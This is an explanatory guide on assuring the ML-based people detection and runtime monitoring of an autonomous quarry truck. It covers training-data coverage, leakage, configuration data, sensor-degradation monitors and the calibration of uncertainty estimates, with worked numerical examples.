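Even with an empty cell in the training data, the software may have learnt enough from people crouching in daylight to detect the fitter. If the truck detects people reliably in staged crossings under exactly the conditions missing from the training data, the company can accept the gap. If the test data have the same empty cell, nobody knows how the truck will perform in those conditions.

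### What synthetic images can and cannot supply

The supplier may offer to fill the cell with synthetic images, for example by digitally adding dust to its 240 images of people in grey overalls crouching on clear nights. Hawkins and colleagues accept this kind of addition when real data would be too dangerous or too expensive to collect. Here, it would avoid the need for anyone to kneel in front of a 90-tonne truck.

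Synthetic images also let the supplier vary one condition at a time. The supplier can show the software the same fitter in ten densities of dust and find out when it starts to miss him. In an illustrative example by Paterson and colleagues, the detector meets its requirement up to an artificial fog level of 0.5 and fails beyond it. For the quarry, someone would have to work out what visibility in metres such a level represents.

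Synthetic images cannot show effects of dust that their makers did not know about or left out. At night, the truck's own headlights light up the dust in front of it, and real dust may hide a person who would look only slightly greyer in an image with added dust. Adding dust to a camera image also provides no information about how dust affects the lidar. Hawkins and colleagues note that every simulation simplifies the real world, and require developers to identify the differences and show that these do not matter for safety.

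One way to do this is to create synthetic images for a cell that already has real ones. Suppose the software misses 20% of crouching people in real daytime dust but only 6% in synthetic daytime dust. The synthetic dust is too easy, so a good result in synthetic dust at night would be weak evidence that the software works in real dust at night.

Paterson and colleagues allow synthetic images in the final verification data when real ones can't be obtained. In a quarry, the company can usually record real images using a dummy in overalls, a parked truck with its sensors on, and a second truck that drives past on a dry night to raise dust. It should insist on real recordings for the final check and have the supplier count synthetic images separately in every table.

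### Why the data sets must stay apart

AMLAS requires three data sets. The supplier uses development data to train and adjust the model, and internal test data to compare candidate versions and choose one. People independent of the developers must collect and manage the verification data, which are used only once the developers consider a version fit for release.

The verification team also has a different aim. Hawkins and colleagues say it should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Its data therefore need not be balanced or complete, and should contain disproportionately many difficult cases. The miss rate on such data may be higher than the truck's average in normal work, so the company should compare results condition by condition.

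If information from the test data gets into development, the results look better than they should. Engineers call this leakage, and it often happens by accident. Suppose the supplier films people crossing a road and randomly assigns each image to training or testing. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, and one may end up in each set. If 60% of the test images have such a near-copy in the training data, the software might miss 1% of the people in those images and 11% in the rest. The reported miss rate would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11% = 5%, but it would be 11% at a new quarry, where every image is new. The supplier can prevent this by assigning whole days, sites and people to one set or the other.

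A less obvious problem is that choosing the version with the best test result tends to make that result too optimistic. Suppose the supplier trains 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 8% of people, and tests them all on the same 100 crossings. If their misses are independent, it is more likely than not that at least one version will miss three people or fewer by luck. The supplier will choose that version and may honestly report a miss rate of 3%. To find the true rate, the supplier would need to test the chosen version on data that played no part in the choice.

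Feedback from a failed test can have the same effect, even if the company keeps its recordings private. If the company tells the supplier that the truck missed a kneeling dummy at the third bend, the developers can recreate that scene and train on it. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a model can learn to avoid one failure and still fail in similar cases. The company should report the type of failure, such as "kneeling people in dust", and use new recordings for the next test.

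The assessor can look for leakage by asking for the date, site and people in each recording and checking for overlaps between the sets. A much higher miss rate on the company's own recordings is another warning sign, although it may also mean that the training data were not relevant to this quarry.

### Maps and settings

Wrong configuration data can cause a system to fail even when its equipment works correctly. In 2017, Russia lost a weather satellite worth 2.6 billion roubles, about $45 million. A deputy prime minister said that the rocket had been programmed to take off from Baikonur, but it was launched from Vostochny. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) lists this among its accidents involving data. It also lists the 1965 flight of Gemini V, which landed 80 miles short because the spacecraft's computer used a slightly wrong figure for the Earth's rotation.

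The club's *Data Safety Guidance* sets out a process for deciding how much checking such data need. The current edition, version 4.0 of February 2026, has three volumes, and SCSC describes the process as substantially the same as before. The user lists each item of data, such as the haul road map, and asks which of its properties matter for safety and what could happen if it lost them. The answers lead to a data safety assurance level, which indicates how rigorously to show that the data have those properties.

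The level, from 1 to 4, depends on severity and likelihood. On the five-step severity scale in the 2025 edition, a single death counts as "major", the second-highest step. Likelihood is high, medium or low, depending on five questions:

- How directly would an error lead to an accident?
- How much does the system depend on the data?
- How easily can someone guard against errors?
- How likely is someone to detect an error in time?
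- How easily can the system correct an error or work around it?

Suppose the map lacks a new footpath, and the truck slows down only at crossings on the map. The truck depends completely on the map, which indicates a high likelihood. If a driver compares every new map with the road, the chance of detecting the error indicates a medium likelihood. The guidance uses the lowest likelihood that any valid answer gives, so the result is medium. A single optimistic answer can therefore reduce the amount of checking. The guidance accepts an answer only if the safeguard is in place, so the company should ask for the driver's signed record before it agrees to "medium".

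At every level, the guidance highly recommends documenting what the data are for, tracing the requirements for them, and recording whether they comply. At levels 1 and 2 it also recommends naming an owner for the data and recording why a source is trustworthy, and at levels 3 and 4 it highly recommends both. One technique for the higher levels that would suit the quarry well is for the supplier to convert the truck's finished map back into survey coordinates and compare them with the original survey. This would reveal a shifted road or a wrong unit but not a footpath that the surveyor had left out, so the driver's check is still necessary.

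Settings need the same care, because changing one number can change how the truck behaves. During flight tests of the Boeing 737 MAX, a change to configuration data gave the flight control software MCAS more authority, without a new safety assessment. The Safety-Critical Systems Club names that software as the principal cause of two crashes. At the quarry, a technician might raise the confidence threshold for detecting people from 0.5 to 0.7 to reduce needless stops. The truck would stop less often for dust clouds, but it would probably also miss more people. The club wants all its principles to hold again after any change or reuse, so the company should not accept settings copied from another quarry without a new check.

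The company cannot inspect every file, so it also has to judge how well the supplier manages data in general. The 2025 edition of the guidance includes a questionnaire for assessing a supplier's data maturity. The company could add questions based on the recommended measures, such as which data trained the version on offer, where the test data came from, who can edit the map, and who would notice a wrong edit. It should ask for a record to support each answer. Even if the answers are good, the company still needs to check the supplier's coverage table, because a supplier with excellent procedures can have an empty cell in it.

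### Can anyone show that the data are complete?

The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data* calls for data that sufficiently cover all operating scenarios in the defined environment. A sceptic can object that this is impossible outdoors. The quarry table has 24 cells, but adding four seasons, five distances and three kinds of load a person might carry would bring it to 1,440. Hawkins and colleagues reach 16,856 combinations for road signs with only three varying conditions, because there are 43 types of sign. Distance is also continuous, so someone has to divide it into bands, and a band from 10 to 40 metres could hide that detection fails beyond 25.

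The objection is hardest to answer when it concerns conditions that nobody has listed. For example, a man carrying a large sheet of plywood may hardly look like a person. If the table has no column for people hidden by what they carry, it won't show that examples like him are missing from the data. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working on how to show that a description of the operating limits is complete.

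Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot have complete data. They ask developers to identify what is missing and explain why the system is safe without it. Often the explanation will be that the system does not operate in the conditions the missing data would cover.

This works for known gaps if the restriction depends on something that people or the truck can observe. A rule that the truck must not approach crouching people in grey overalls is useless, because the truck would have to detect them first. But the shift supervisor can stop the trucks whenever it is dark and he can't see the marker post at 40 metres. This rules out the whole bottom row of the table, including people in reflective jackets, whom the truck may detect quite well. If thick dust at night makes up 3% of working hours, the company loses that 3% until someone collects data for the empty cell and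 tests the truck in those conditions.

The company can also estimate how often unlisted conditions occur. It could film the haul road for a year, choose 500 encounters with people at random and check whether each fits a cell in the table. If they all do, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of encounters fall outside the table, provided that the site and the work stay the same. The truck may still miss every person in that 0.6%. A fence between the footpath and the haul road also protects people the truck might miss, such as the man with the plywood, because it works whatever they look like.

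## Can the system tell when its incoming data have become worse?

Even if the supplier trained the truck on excellent images, it will sometimes have to work with a muddy lens, a position reading that arrives late or a lidar scan full of dust. Its runtime monitors have to detect these problems while the truck still has room to stop. The simplest checks examine one sensor by itself. More elaborate ones compare its readings with those from another sensor, with a prediction or with the training data.

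### Self-tests, ranges and clocks

A built-in test checks a sensor's own parts, for example whether the lidar's laser fires and its mirror turns at the right speed. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), calls for such tests to report the health of anything that feeds data to the software, periodically or on demand. A lidar in thick dust passes its self-test because its parts still work, even though the dust makes its data worse.

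A range check rejects impossible values, such as a position outside the quarry. Software can also use range checks to look for unfamiliar conditions, by storing the lowest and highest value of each quantity in the training data and rejecting anything outside those limits. The Safety Critical Systems Club points out that large regions inside the limits may contain no examples. If the training data include thick dust by day and clear air at night, thick dust at night passes the range checks for both dust and light, although the supplier has no image of it.

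Timing checks require both the time the sensor took a reading and the time the message was sent. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), satellite positions occasionally arrive 300 milliseconds late. The quarry truck would move 2.4 metres in that time. Software that keeps a one-second history can insert the late position at its true time and recalculate everything since. A frozen camera that keeps sending the same image with new time stamps would pass a timing check, so the software should also compare each image with the one before.

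### Do the sensors agree?

If the lidar places a parked vehicle 40 metres away and the camera places it at 25, at least one is wrong, and a third sensor may show which. Gammelli and colleagues describe a storm in which a vehicle's camera measurements repeatedly fail a consistency check while its radar works normally. The software gives the camera less weight until the rain clears.

Comparing sensors reveals a problem only if the problem affects them differently. The quarry truck's camera and lidar both use light, so a dust cloud can hide a surveyor from both, and both will then show an empty road. A second satellite receiver on the cab roof may not help with position either, because reflections from the quarry wall can shift both receivers' readings by 3 metres in the same direction.

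Shared errors can also make the software underestimate its uncertainty. Suppose two receivers each have a typical error of 0.4 metres. If their errors are independent, averaging the two positions reduces the typical error to 0.4/√2 = 0.28 metres. If both receivers make the same error, the average still has a typical error of 0.4 metres, but software that treats the errors as independent will report 0.28. Gammelli and colleagues warn that this can happen when sensors share a mounting or a map, or when one data stream already includes measurements from the other. For each pair of sensors used to check each other, the company should ask which single event could cause errors in both.

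### Does the reading match the prediction?

A tracking filter is software that estimates where something is by repeatedly predicting the next measurement and then correcting the estimate with the actual one. The best known is the Kalman filter. It also calculates how large the difference between the two should normally be, which provides a test of the data:

d = (measured value − predicted value)² / S

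S is the expected variance of the difference, which is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the measurement. If the filter's assumptions are correct, d follows a chi-square distribution. For a single measured quantity, d exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, so an engineer might reject any reading whose d is above that threshold. If the filter tests two quantities together, such as distance east and distance north, the 1% threshold is 9.21.

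Suppose the truck receives one satellite position a second, and the filter predicts that it is now 100 metres along the haul road. The standard deviation is 0.3 metres for the prediction and 0.4 metres for the receiver, so S = 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. A reading of 101 metres gives d = 1²/0.25 = 4, and the filter accepts it. A reading of 101.5 metres gives d = 1.5²/0.25 = 9, and the filter rejects it. The receiver may be at fault, or the truck may have skidded and made the prediction wrong.

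This threshold also rejects one good reading in a hundred, or 36 an hour. To avoid so many false alarms, *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) declares a fault only after several consecutive failed checks. If the truck's software waited for three, and successive errors were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in 280 hours. But the alarm for a real fault would come two seconds later, and at full speed the truck would travel another 16 metres in that time.

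A slow drift can pass the test because the filter follows it. Suppose the receiver's error grows by 5 centimetres a second. With these variances, the filter corrects its estimate by 0.09/0.25 = 36% of each difference, so the estimate drifts too. The average difference settles at 0.05/0.36, or about 14 centimetres. Readings then fail the test 1.3% of the time instead of 1%, an increase too small to notice. Yet after a minute, the truck is almost 3 metres from where its software places it.

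Gammelli and colleagues recommend tracking a moving average of d for each sensor to expose slow degradation. This works well if the receiver becomes noisier, because doubling the typical difference raises the average of d from 1 to 4. However, the drift in this example raises it only to 1.08. A better check would use a measurement that does not depend on satellites, such as the lidar's distance to a surveyed post. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) tests sudden steps, drifts and oscillating faults separately. The company should ask for separate results for each type of fault, because a system that detects most sudden steps may still miss drifts.

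According to *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019), the test also assumes that the differences average zero and follow a normal distribution, which a time delay or an imperfect model can prevent. An unnoticed delay of half a second would put every position 4 metres behind at full speed, so a working receiver would constantly fail the test. A technician could stop the alarms by raising S from 0.25 to 4 and slowing the truck a little, but the filter would then accept errors of up to 5 metres. The company should ask what variances the filter uses and compare them with errors measured at surveyed points in the quarry.

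None of this helps with a person the truck has never detected, because the filter has no predicted position for that person to compare with the incoming data.

### When a position must not be used

Aviation has a well-developed rule for deciding when a satellite position is too uncertain to use. The rule depends on integrity, which the European Space Agency describes as a measure of the trust users can place in the correctness of the information. The receiver continuously calculates a protection level, a distance that the actual position error should exceed only with a very small, stated probability. The alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system issues a warning or disables its output, as Swift Navigation's *What is an Alert Limit?* explains.

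The time to alert sets a deadline for this warning. Inside GNSS, a satellite navigation magazine, defines it as the longest time allowed from the start of a fault until the fault ends or users receive an alert. ESA lists different requirements for each phase of flight. For one type of en-route flight, the horizontal alert limit is 4 nautical miles and the time to alert is five minutes. For a Category I precision approach, in which the aircraft descends towards the runway on instruments, the limits are 40 metres horizontally and 10 to 15 metres vertically, and the time to alert is six seconds. *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, in the same magazine, reports that EGNOS, Europe's correction service for satellite positions, allots 5.2 of the six seconds to the service itself and 0.8 to the user's display.

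Suppose a position error of more than 2 metres could put one of the truck's wheels over the edge of the road, so the alert limit is 2 metres. On an open stretch the protection level is 1.2 metres, and the truck can use the position. Below the quarry wall, where the receiver has fewer satellites in view, the protection level rises to 3.5 metres. The truck must not use the position there, even if the actual error is only half a metre, and the company loses some working time. A protection level of 1.2 metres is dangerous when the actual error is 3 metres, because the truck carries on without a warning.

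The aviation figures do not apply to a quarry. The truck would travel 48 metres in six seconds at full speed. ESA also cautions that nobody has characterised EGNOS performance for non-aviation receivers that process its messages differently. A receiver can detect one faulty signal by comparing positions calculated from different sets of satellites, but a quarry wall may reflect several signals at once. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* also discusses deliberate interference through faked correction messages, on which demanding users rely for both accuracy and integrity information. The company can at least park the truck at surveyed points, including some below the wall, and count how often the actual error exceeds the protection level.

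Camera software has no equally well-established equivalent. When a road looks empty in an image, no standard calculation can put an upper limit on the probability that someone is standing there.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that differ from the data on which a model was trained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two main kinds of difference. In a covariate shift, familiar things appear in new conditions, as when a fitter is seen through thick dust or a blurred camera. In a semantic shift, the things are new or their labels have changed. A man hidden behind a sheet of plywood might count as a semantic shift if the training data contain nobody like him.

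Many detectors reduce each image to a list of numbers that describes its features, then measure how far that list is from the lists for the training images. Others are trained to reconstruct familiar images and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Both methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm.

*Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, from the German software research institute Fraunhofer IESE, scores batches of images by their distance from the training data. For a model trained on German traffic signs, ten batches of sign images scored between 0 and 0.11, while ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. For a person detector trained on a general image collection, familiar batches scored up to 0.15 and batches of city street scenes scored about 0.44. Fraunhofer IESE attributes this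 smaller gap to the similarity of the two collections. Images of the same haul road before and after the dust rises may be even more similar, so the gap may be smaller still. The sign example used batches of 50 images, which a camera taking ten images a second needs five seconds to collect. The truck covers 40 metres in that time.

Recent tests under changing conditions are less encouraging. Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar types of object while conditions such as the weather changed for both. Existing detectors that relied on information about the training data fell to around 0.5. The paper's own method adapts to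 the incoming images, and under changed conditions it scored at least 9 percentage points higher than the alternatives on a benchmark based on ImageNet, a large public image collection. The drop in existing detectors' scores suggests that, at the quarry, a detector that notices the man with the plywood in clear air may fail to single him out in dust, when everything looks unfamiliar.

Most of these detectors also score whole images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, finds very few techniques for object detection, the task the truck performs. If a person fills 1% of an image and ordinary road fills the rest, a detector that scores the whole image may well classify it as familiar.

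*Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests software that predicts how traffic will move. The test data come partly from cities that were not in the training data, and they include rain, sleet and snow, which the training data lacked. A truck supplier could similarly train its detector on data from nine quarries in clear air and test it at a tenth in dust.

Even a good detector can only indicate whether an input is unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues stress that unfamiliar does not mean unsafe, since a system may handle something new well. A freshly painted crusher could trigger an alarm even though the truck detects everyone near it. Conversely, a new object may share its texture or shape with a familiar one. For example, a fitter crouching in grey overalls may look so much like the boulders in the training images that the detector raises no alarm.

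### Misses, false alarms and delay

Three figures describe how well a monitor works. Its missed detection rate is the share of degraded episodes in which it raises no alarm. Its false alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, for example per working hour. Its detection delay is the time from the start of the degradation to the alarm. An AUROC gives none of these, because it summarises all thresholds and the truck will use only one. Hodge and colleagues want the requirement to specify a false alarm rate and the detection rate the monitor must reach at the same threshold.

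Suppose the truck's dust monitor calculates a score between 0 and 1 from scattered lidar reflections and stops the truck when the score exceeds a threshold. The company stages 200 episodes of thick dust and records 500 hours of work without any. Illustrative results follow.

| Alarm threshold | Dust episodes missed | Needless stops in 500 hours | Average delay | Distance travelled before the alarm at full speed |
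|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24 of 200 (12%) | 10 | 2.5 seconds | 20 metres |
| 0.5 | 8 of 200 (4%) | 50 | 1.2 seconds | 10 metres |
| 0.3 | 2 of 200 (1%) | 500 | 0.5 seconds | 4 metres |

On a dry road the truck needs 17 metres to stop. If a surveyor is standing 30 metres beyond the point where the dust begins, a threshold of 0.7 is too high, because the truck needs 20 + 17 = 37 metres. At 0.5 it needs 27 metres on average, which leaves little margin if the alarm takes longer than average, and at 0.3 it needs 21 metres.

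Lowering the threshold to 0.3 causes more needless stops. If each lasts two minutes, the truck loses almost 17 of the 500 hours, compared with less than two at 0.5. If thick dust occurs once in ten working hours, only about one alarm in eleven at 0.3 will be real, and the supervisor may get used to ignoring them. The company might reasonably choose 0.3 on the stretch where fitters and surveyors work and 0.5 where a fence keeps people out.

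A monitor can also add up evidence over several scans instead of judging each one alone. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies this to errors in predicting how other road users will move, and measures the worst-case average detection delay. In a simplified version for the truck, the software takes the prediction error in each scan, subtracts 20 centimetres and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 1 metre. Normal errors average 10 centimetres, so the total stays near zero. In thick dust, errors average 40 centimetres and the alarm comes after about five scans, or half a second. In lighter dust, with errors of 25 centimetres, it takes about twenty scans. Subtracting 20 centimetres prevents most false alarms, but the monitor may take very long to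 detect a deterioration if the average error stays below 20 centimetres.

The supplier's method of counting can change a monitor's figures considerably. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that weather persists for minutes, so successive images are not independent samples. A monitor that misses 4% of dusty images might miss a few images in every episode, which does little harm, or every image in 4% of episodes. The company should ask for results by episode and ask how the supplier decided when each episode began. If the supplier measures the detection delay from when the monitor's own score begins to rise, the figure leaves out any earlier period when visibility had worsened but the score had not changed. Using a separate roadside visibility meter to mark the start avoids this.

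### What to ask the supplier for

The company needs a list of the conditions the monitors recognise, with a measured miss rate and delay for each, and a list of known conditions they do not recognise. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) shows how to write operating conditions as measurable ranges for a car that parks itself, with light in lux, rain in centimetres an hour and fog by visibility in metres. But the ranges must suit the site. The paper's densest fog band covers all visibility below 60 metres, so the quarry's thick dust and the 15-metre limit for stopping the trucks would fall in the same band.

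For the quarry truck, an honest answer might look like this invented one, with the dust threshold at 0.5.

| Condition | Check | Missed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar stops working | Self-test | 0 of 50 | 0.2 seconds |
| Mud covers half the camera lens | Comparison with the lidar | 3 of 60 | 4 seconds |
| Position jumps by 3 metres | Consistency test | 1 of 100 | 1 second |
| Position drifts by 5 centimetres a second | Lidar distance to surveyed posts | 2 of 40 | 40 seconds |
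| Thick dust by day | Dust score | 8 of 200 | 1.2 seconds |
| Thick dust at night | Dust score | Not tested | Unknown |
| Thin film of dirt on both camera and lidar | None | All | No alarm |
| Person hidden by a large object they are carrying | None | All | No alarm |

The company has to compare each delay with what the truck does in the meantime. In the drift row, for example, the position drifts by 2 metres in 40 seconds, which equals the entire alert limit. The supplier could place the posts closer together so that the truck checks its position more often. For the film of dirt, the company has to rely on its fitters to clean the sensors before each shift, and perhaps again during the shift on dusty days.

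The Safety Critical Systems Club wants assurance that the detection of unfamiliar inputs is accurate enough, so the supplier's list needs checking too. The company's testers can do much of this checking cheaply on a closed road. They can cover half the lens with tape, unplug the lidar, delay the position messages by half a second and have a second truck raise dust, then time how long each alarm takes.

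## Can the system's own estimate of its uncertainty be trusted?

Even with clean sensors and clear air, the truck's software can mistake a crouching fitter for a boulder. Many systems therefore attach to each output an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, which the planning software uses to decide whether to slow down. The truck passes the fitter at full speed if the estimate is too low and keeps stopping for boulders if it is too high.

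### Why a confidence score is not a probability

A neural network that sorts objects into types first calculates a raw score for each type. A standard formula then converts these into confidence scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the only types are boulder and person, with raw scores b and p, the formula is:

confidence in "boulder" = eᵇ / (eᵇ + eᵖ)

With b = 4 and p = 1, the confidence is about 95%. Doubling every raw score the network produces would raise this to 99.8% and cut the apparent chance of error from 5% to 0.2%, but the network would label every object as before and so make the same mistakes.

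Training pushes a network's confidence scores towards a sensible level only for the training images. Once the network labels nearly all of those correctly, raising the scores still improves its training result, so it often becomes too confident about new images.

The score may also leave out some sources of error. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* lists three sources besides measurement errors in the training data and new inputs. The inputs may not contain enough information to determine the type, the developers may have chosen an unsuitable kind of model, and training may have produced poor values for the model's parameters. Methods differ in which of these sources they capture, so the company should ask which ones the supplier's score includes.

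A detector also gives confidence scores only to the objects it detects. If the truck fails to detect a surveyor, the surveyor gets no score, so high scores for the detected objects don't show that the truck detected everyone.

### Comparing stated and observed errors

An estimate is well calibrated if outputs with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time. In this invented test, the company checks 3,000 objects that the software labelled harmless. An output is wrong if the object was a person.

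| Stated chance of error | Wrong in clear air | Wrong in dust | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| 5% | 18 of 600 (3%) | 32 of 400 (8%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| 20% | 40 of 400 (10%) | 160 of 600 (27%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The last column shows perfect calibration, so a supplier who showed only that column could truthfully call the software well calibrated. In dust, however, every estimate is too low, and an object given a 1% chance of being a person is a person 3% of the time.

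The expected calibration error, a common summary figure, is the average gap between the stated and observed rates, weighted by the number of outputs in each row. Here it is zero overall but 4.7 percentage points in dust. With enough test data from dust, the supplier can correct the estimates for those conditions by replacing each stated rate with the observed one, such as 1% with 3%. This makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't prevent any mistakes.

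### The Brier score

Calibration alone can't show whether an estimate is useful. Software that gives every output the same 10% chance of error is perfectly calibrated if a tenth of its outputs are wrong, but it can't help the truck decide when to slow down. The Brier score measures both qualities together:

Brier score = average of (u − e)²

Here u is the stated chance of error, and e is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. Lower scores are better. The score splits into three parts:

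Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

The variance is r(1 − r), where r is the overall error rate. It depends only on how often the model is wrong, so no method of estimating uncertainty can change it. To calculate the other two parts, testers group the outputs by stated uncertainty. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's observed error rate and r, so it is high when the estimates separate risky outputs from safe ones. Unreliability is the average squared difference between each group's stated and observed error rates, so it is low when calibration is good.

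Suppose half of the truck's images come from clear air, where the software is wrong 2% of the time, and half from dust, where it is wrong 18% of the time. The overall error rate is 10% and the variance is 0.09. The table compares three ways of estimating the uncertainty.

| Stated in clear air | Stated in dust | Resolution | Unreliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
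| 2% | 18% | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.0836 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.0064 | 0.0041 | 0.0877 |

The third method's estimates are half the true error rate everywhere, yet it scores better than the first. A company that saw only the total score would miss this. It should ask for unreliability as a separate figure, and for the share of it that comes from underestimating the error rate, which researchers report as overconfidence.

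### Ensembles

To build an ensemble, a supplier trains several networks for the same task, each from different random starting values. During operation, the software runs every image through all of them, averages their answers and measures how much they differ.

Suppose five networks each estimate the probability that an object is a person. For one object they give 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8, and for another they all give 0.6. The average is 0.6 both times. The disagreement about the first object suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, so more data might help. The agreement on 0.6 for the second suggests that the image itself is ambiguous.

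Agreement among the networks can also mislead. If all five learned from the same images, and none of these showed anyone in grey overalls crouching in thick dust at night, all five may confidently label the fitter a boulder. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* states that ensembles of neural networks need a lot of computing and give estimates without statistical guarantees. If one network takes 30 milliseconds per image, the truck travels 0.24 metres at full speed before it has an answer, and running five in succession increases this to 1.2 metres.

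### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, using a set of past errors to calculate a limit that the next error will probably not exceed. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) describe the standard method and then refine it in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*.

Suppose the supplier measures the error in the truck's estimated distance to a person in 199 staged encounters and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For N errors and a permitted failure rate α, the limit is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With α = 5%, that is position 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th error is 0.8 metres, there is at least a 95% chance that the next error will be 0.8 metres or less.

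This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when ranked together with the old ones, and 190 of those places are within the limit. The method needs no assumptions about how the network works or the shape of the error distribution, but the new case must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. If the supplier measured all 199 errors in clear air and the truck now works in dust, the guarantee no longer applies. The truck will keep using 0.8 metres unless some other check detects the dust.

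Even if the calibration data include the right share of dust, the guarantee covers only the average across all encounters. If a tenth of encounters involve dust, the limit could meet a 95% guarantee by holding 99% of the time in clear air and only 59% in dust (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%).

Geng and colleagues therefore divide a system's possible states into regions and calculate a separate limit for each. They give the example of camera images, which may blur at high speed. On a simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, they report tighter results than an earlier method whose limits varied with time. The quarry truck could have separate limits for dust and clear air, but each would need its own data. With fewer than 19 measured errors, the formula gives no 95% limit.

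Errors in successive images depend on one another, which adds a further difficulty. A cautious solution is to divide the permitted failure rate among the images. For the limits to hold across all of ten images with 95% probability, the limit for each image must hold with 99.5% probability. With 199 measured errors, that limit is the largest error measured, and for twenty images 199 errors are too few to set any limit. Geng and colleagues describe newer methods that reduce this excess caution by treating a whole sequence as one case. For the truck, a case would be its entire approach to a person.

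### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper leaves the trained model unchanged and estimates its errors from outside. It relies on quality factors, which are conditions that people can name and the system can measure, such as visibility, light and dirt on the lens. Building one takes four steps:

1. Developers run the model on labelled images and record the quality factors for each image and whether the output was right.
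2. An algorithm builds a decision tree, which splits the images by one factor at a time into groups with similar error rates.
3. Developers count the errors in each group on fresh calibration data that represent the intended use.
4. They calculate a cautious upper bound for each group's error rate.

During operation, the wrapper finds which group the new image belongs to and gives that group's bound as the uncertainty. A separate part estimates how likely the system is to be outside its intended scope. The wrapper thus covers all three parts of the classification: model fit, input quality and scope.

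Suppose one group on the truck contains images from daylight and light dust with a clean lens. The model was wrong in 5 of the 500 calibration images, so the observed error rate is 1%. The true rate could be higher, because the supplier may have been lucky. If it were about 2.1%, a sample of 500 images would contain five or fewer errors only 5% of the time. The wrapper therefore gives 2.1%, the one-sided 95% upper bound, instead of 1%. For 99.9% confidence, the bound would be about 3.3%. With 50 errors in 5,000 images, the observed rate would still be 1%, but the 95% bound would fall to about 1.3%.

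This calculation treats the images as independent. If the 500 images show 20 people in 25 successive frames each, the supplier has evidence about 20 encounters, and the true uncertainty could be much higher than 2.1%.

The groups also have hard boundaries, so a pedestrian at 14.9 metres can fall into one group and a pedestrian at 15.1 metres into another with a much higher uncertainty. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* tested five smoother alternatives with an existing detector and simulated pedestrians in varied weather. The best of them, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a Brier score of 0.119, slightly better than the single tree's 0.122. But its unreliability was 0.113, compared with 0.0007 for the single tree, and more than half of that 0.113 came from overconfidence. The single tree is therefore the better choice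 for a safety function, even though its estimates change abruptly.

A wrapper accounts only for the factors its developers have listed. If they did not include whether a person is hidden by what they are carrying, the wrapper gives the same estimate for the man with the plywood as for anyone else. Some factors may also be unknown when they are most needed. In the pedestrian simulation, the distance to the pedestrian was always available, but a truck that has failed to detect a surveyor has no distance to give its wrapper. The wrapper would have to use only factors that can be measured without detecting anyone, or give the miss rate for a person assumed to be 30 metres ahead.

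Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance take a newer approach for their self-parking car. They link weather, light and speed with evidence about the model and its data in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each link carries probabilities. They identify these conditions by working backwards from a possible accident to its causes. During operation, the software enters the measured conditions into the network and calculates the probability that the detector is working correctly, along with a variance for that probability. The variance helps because a 95% probability is less trustworthy when it is based on little evidence.

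They also let an algorithm refine the operating limits using simulation results. One example rule for a low sun accepts weak vehicle lighting but excludes lighting above about 60 lux. The rule may be an accident of the simulation, but an engineer can at least see it and question it.

### Combining estimates from several images

The truck takes many images of a person as it approaches, so its software can combine them. Suppose the software labels the same object a boulder in three successive images, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. If the errors are independent, the probability that all three labels are wrong is the product of these uncertainties, 0.002. But the errors may not be independent, because the same dust, darkness and grey overalls could cause all three. If one cause makes the software wrong in every image in 10% of such encounters, the true uncertainty is at least 0.1, which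 is fifty times the product.

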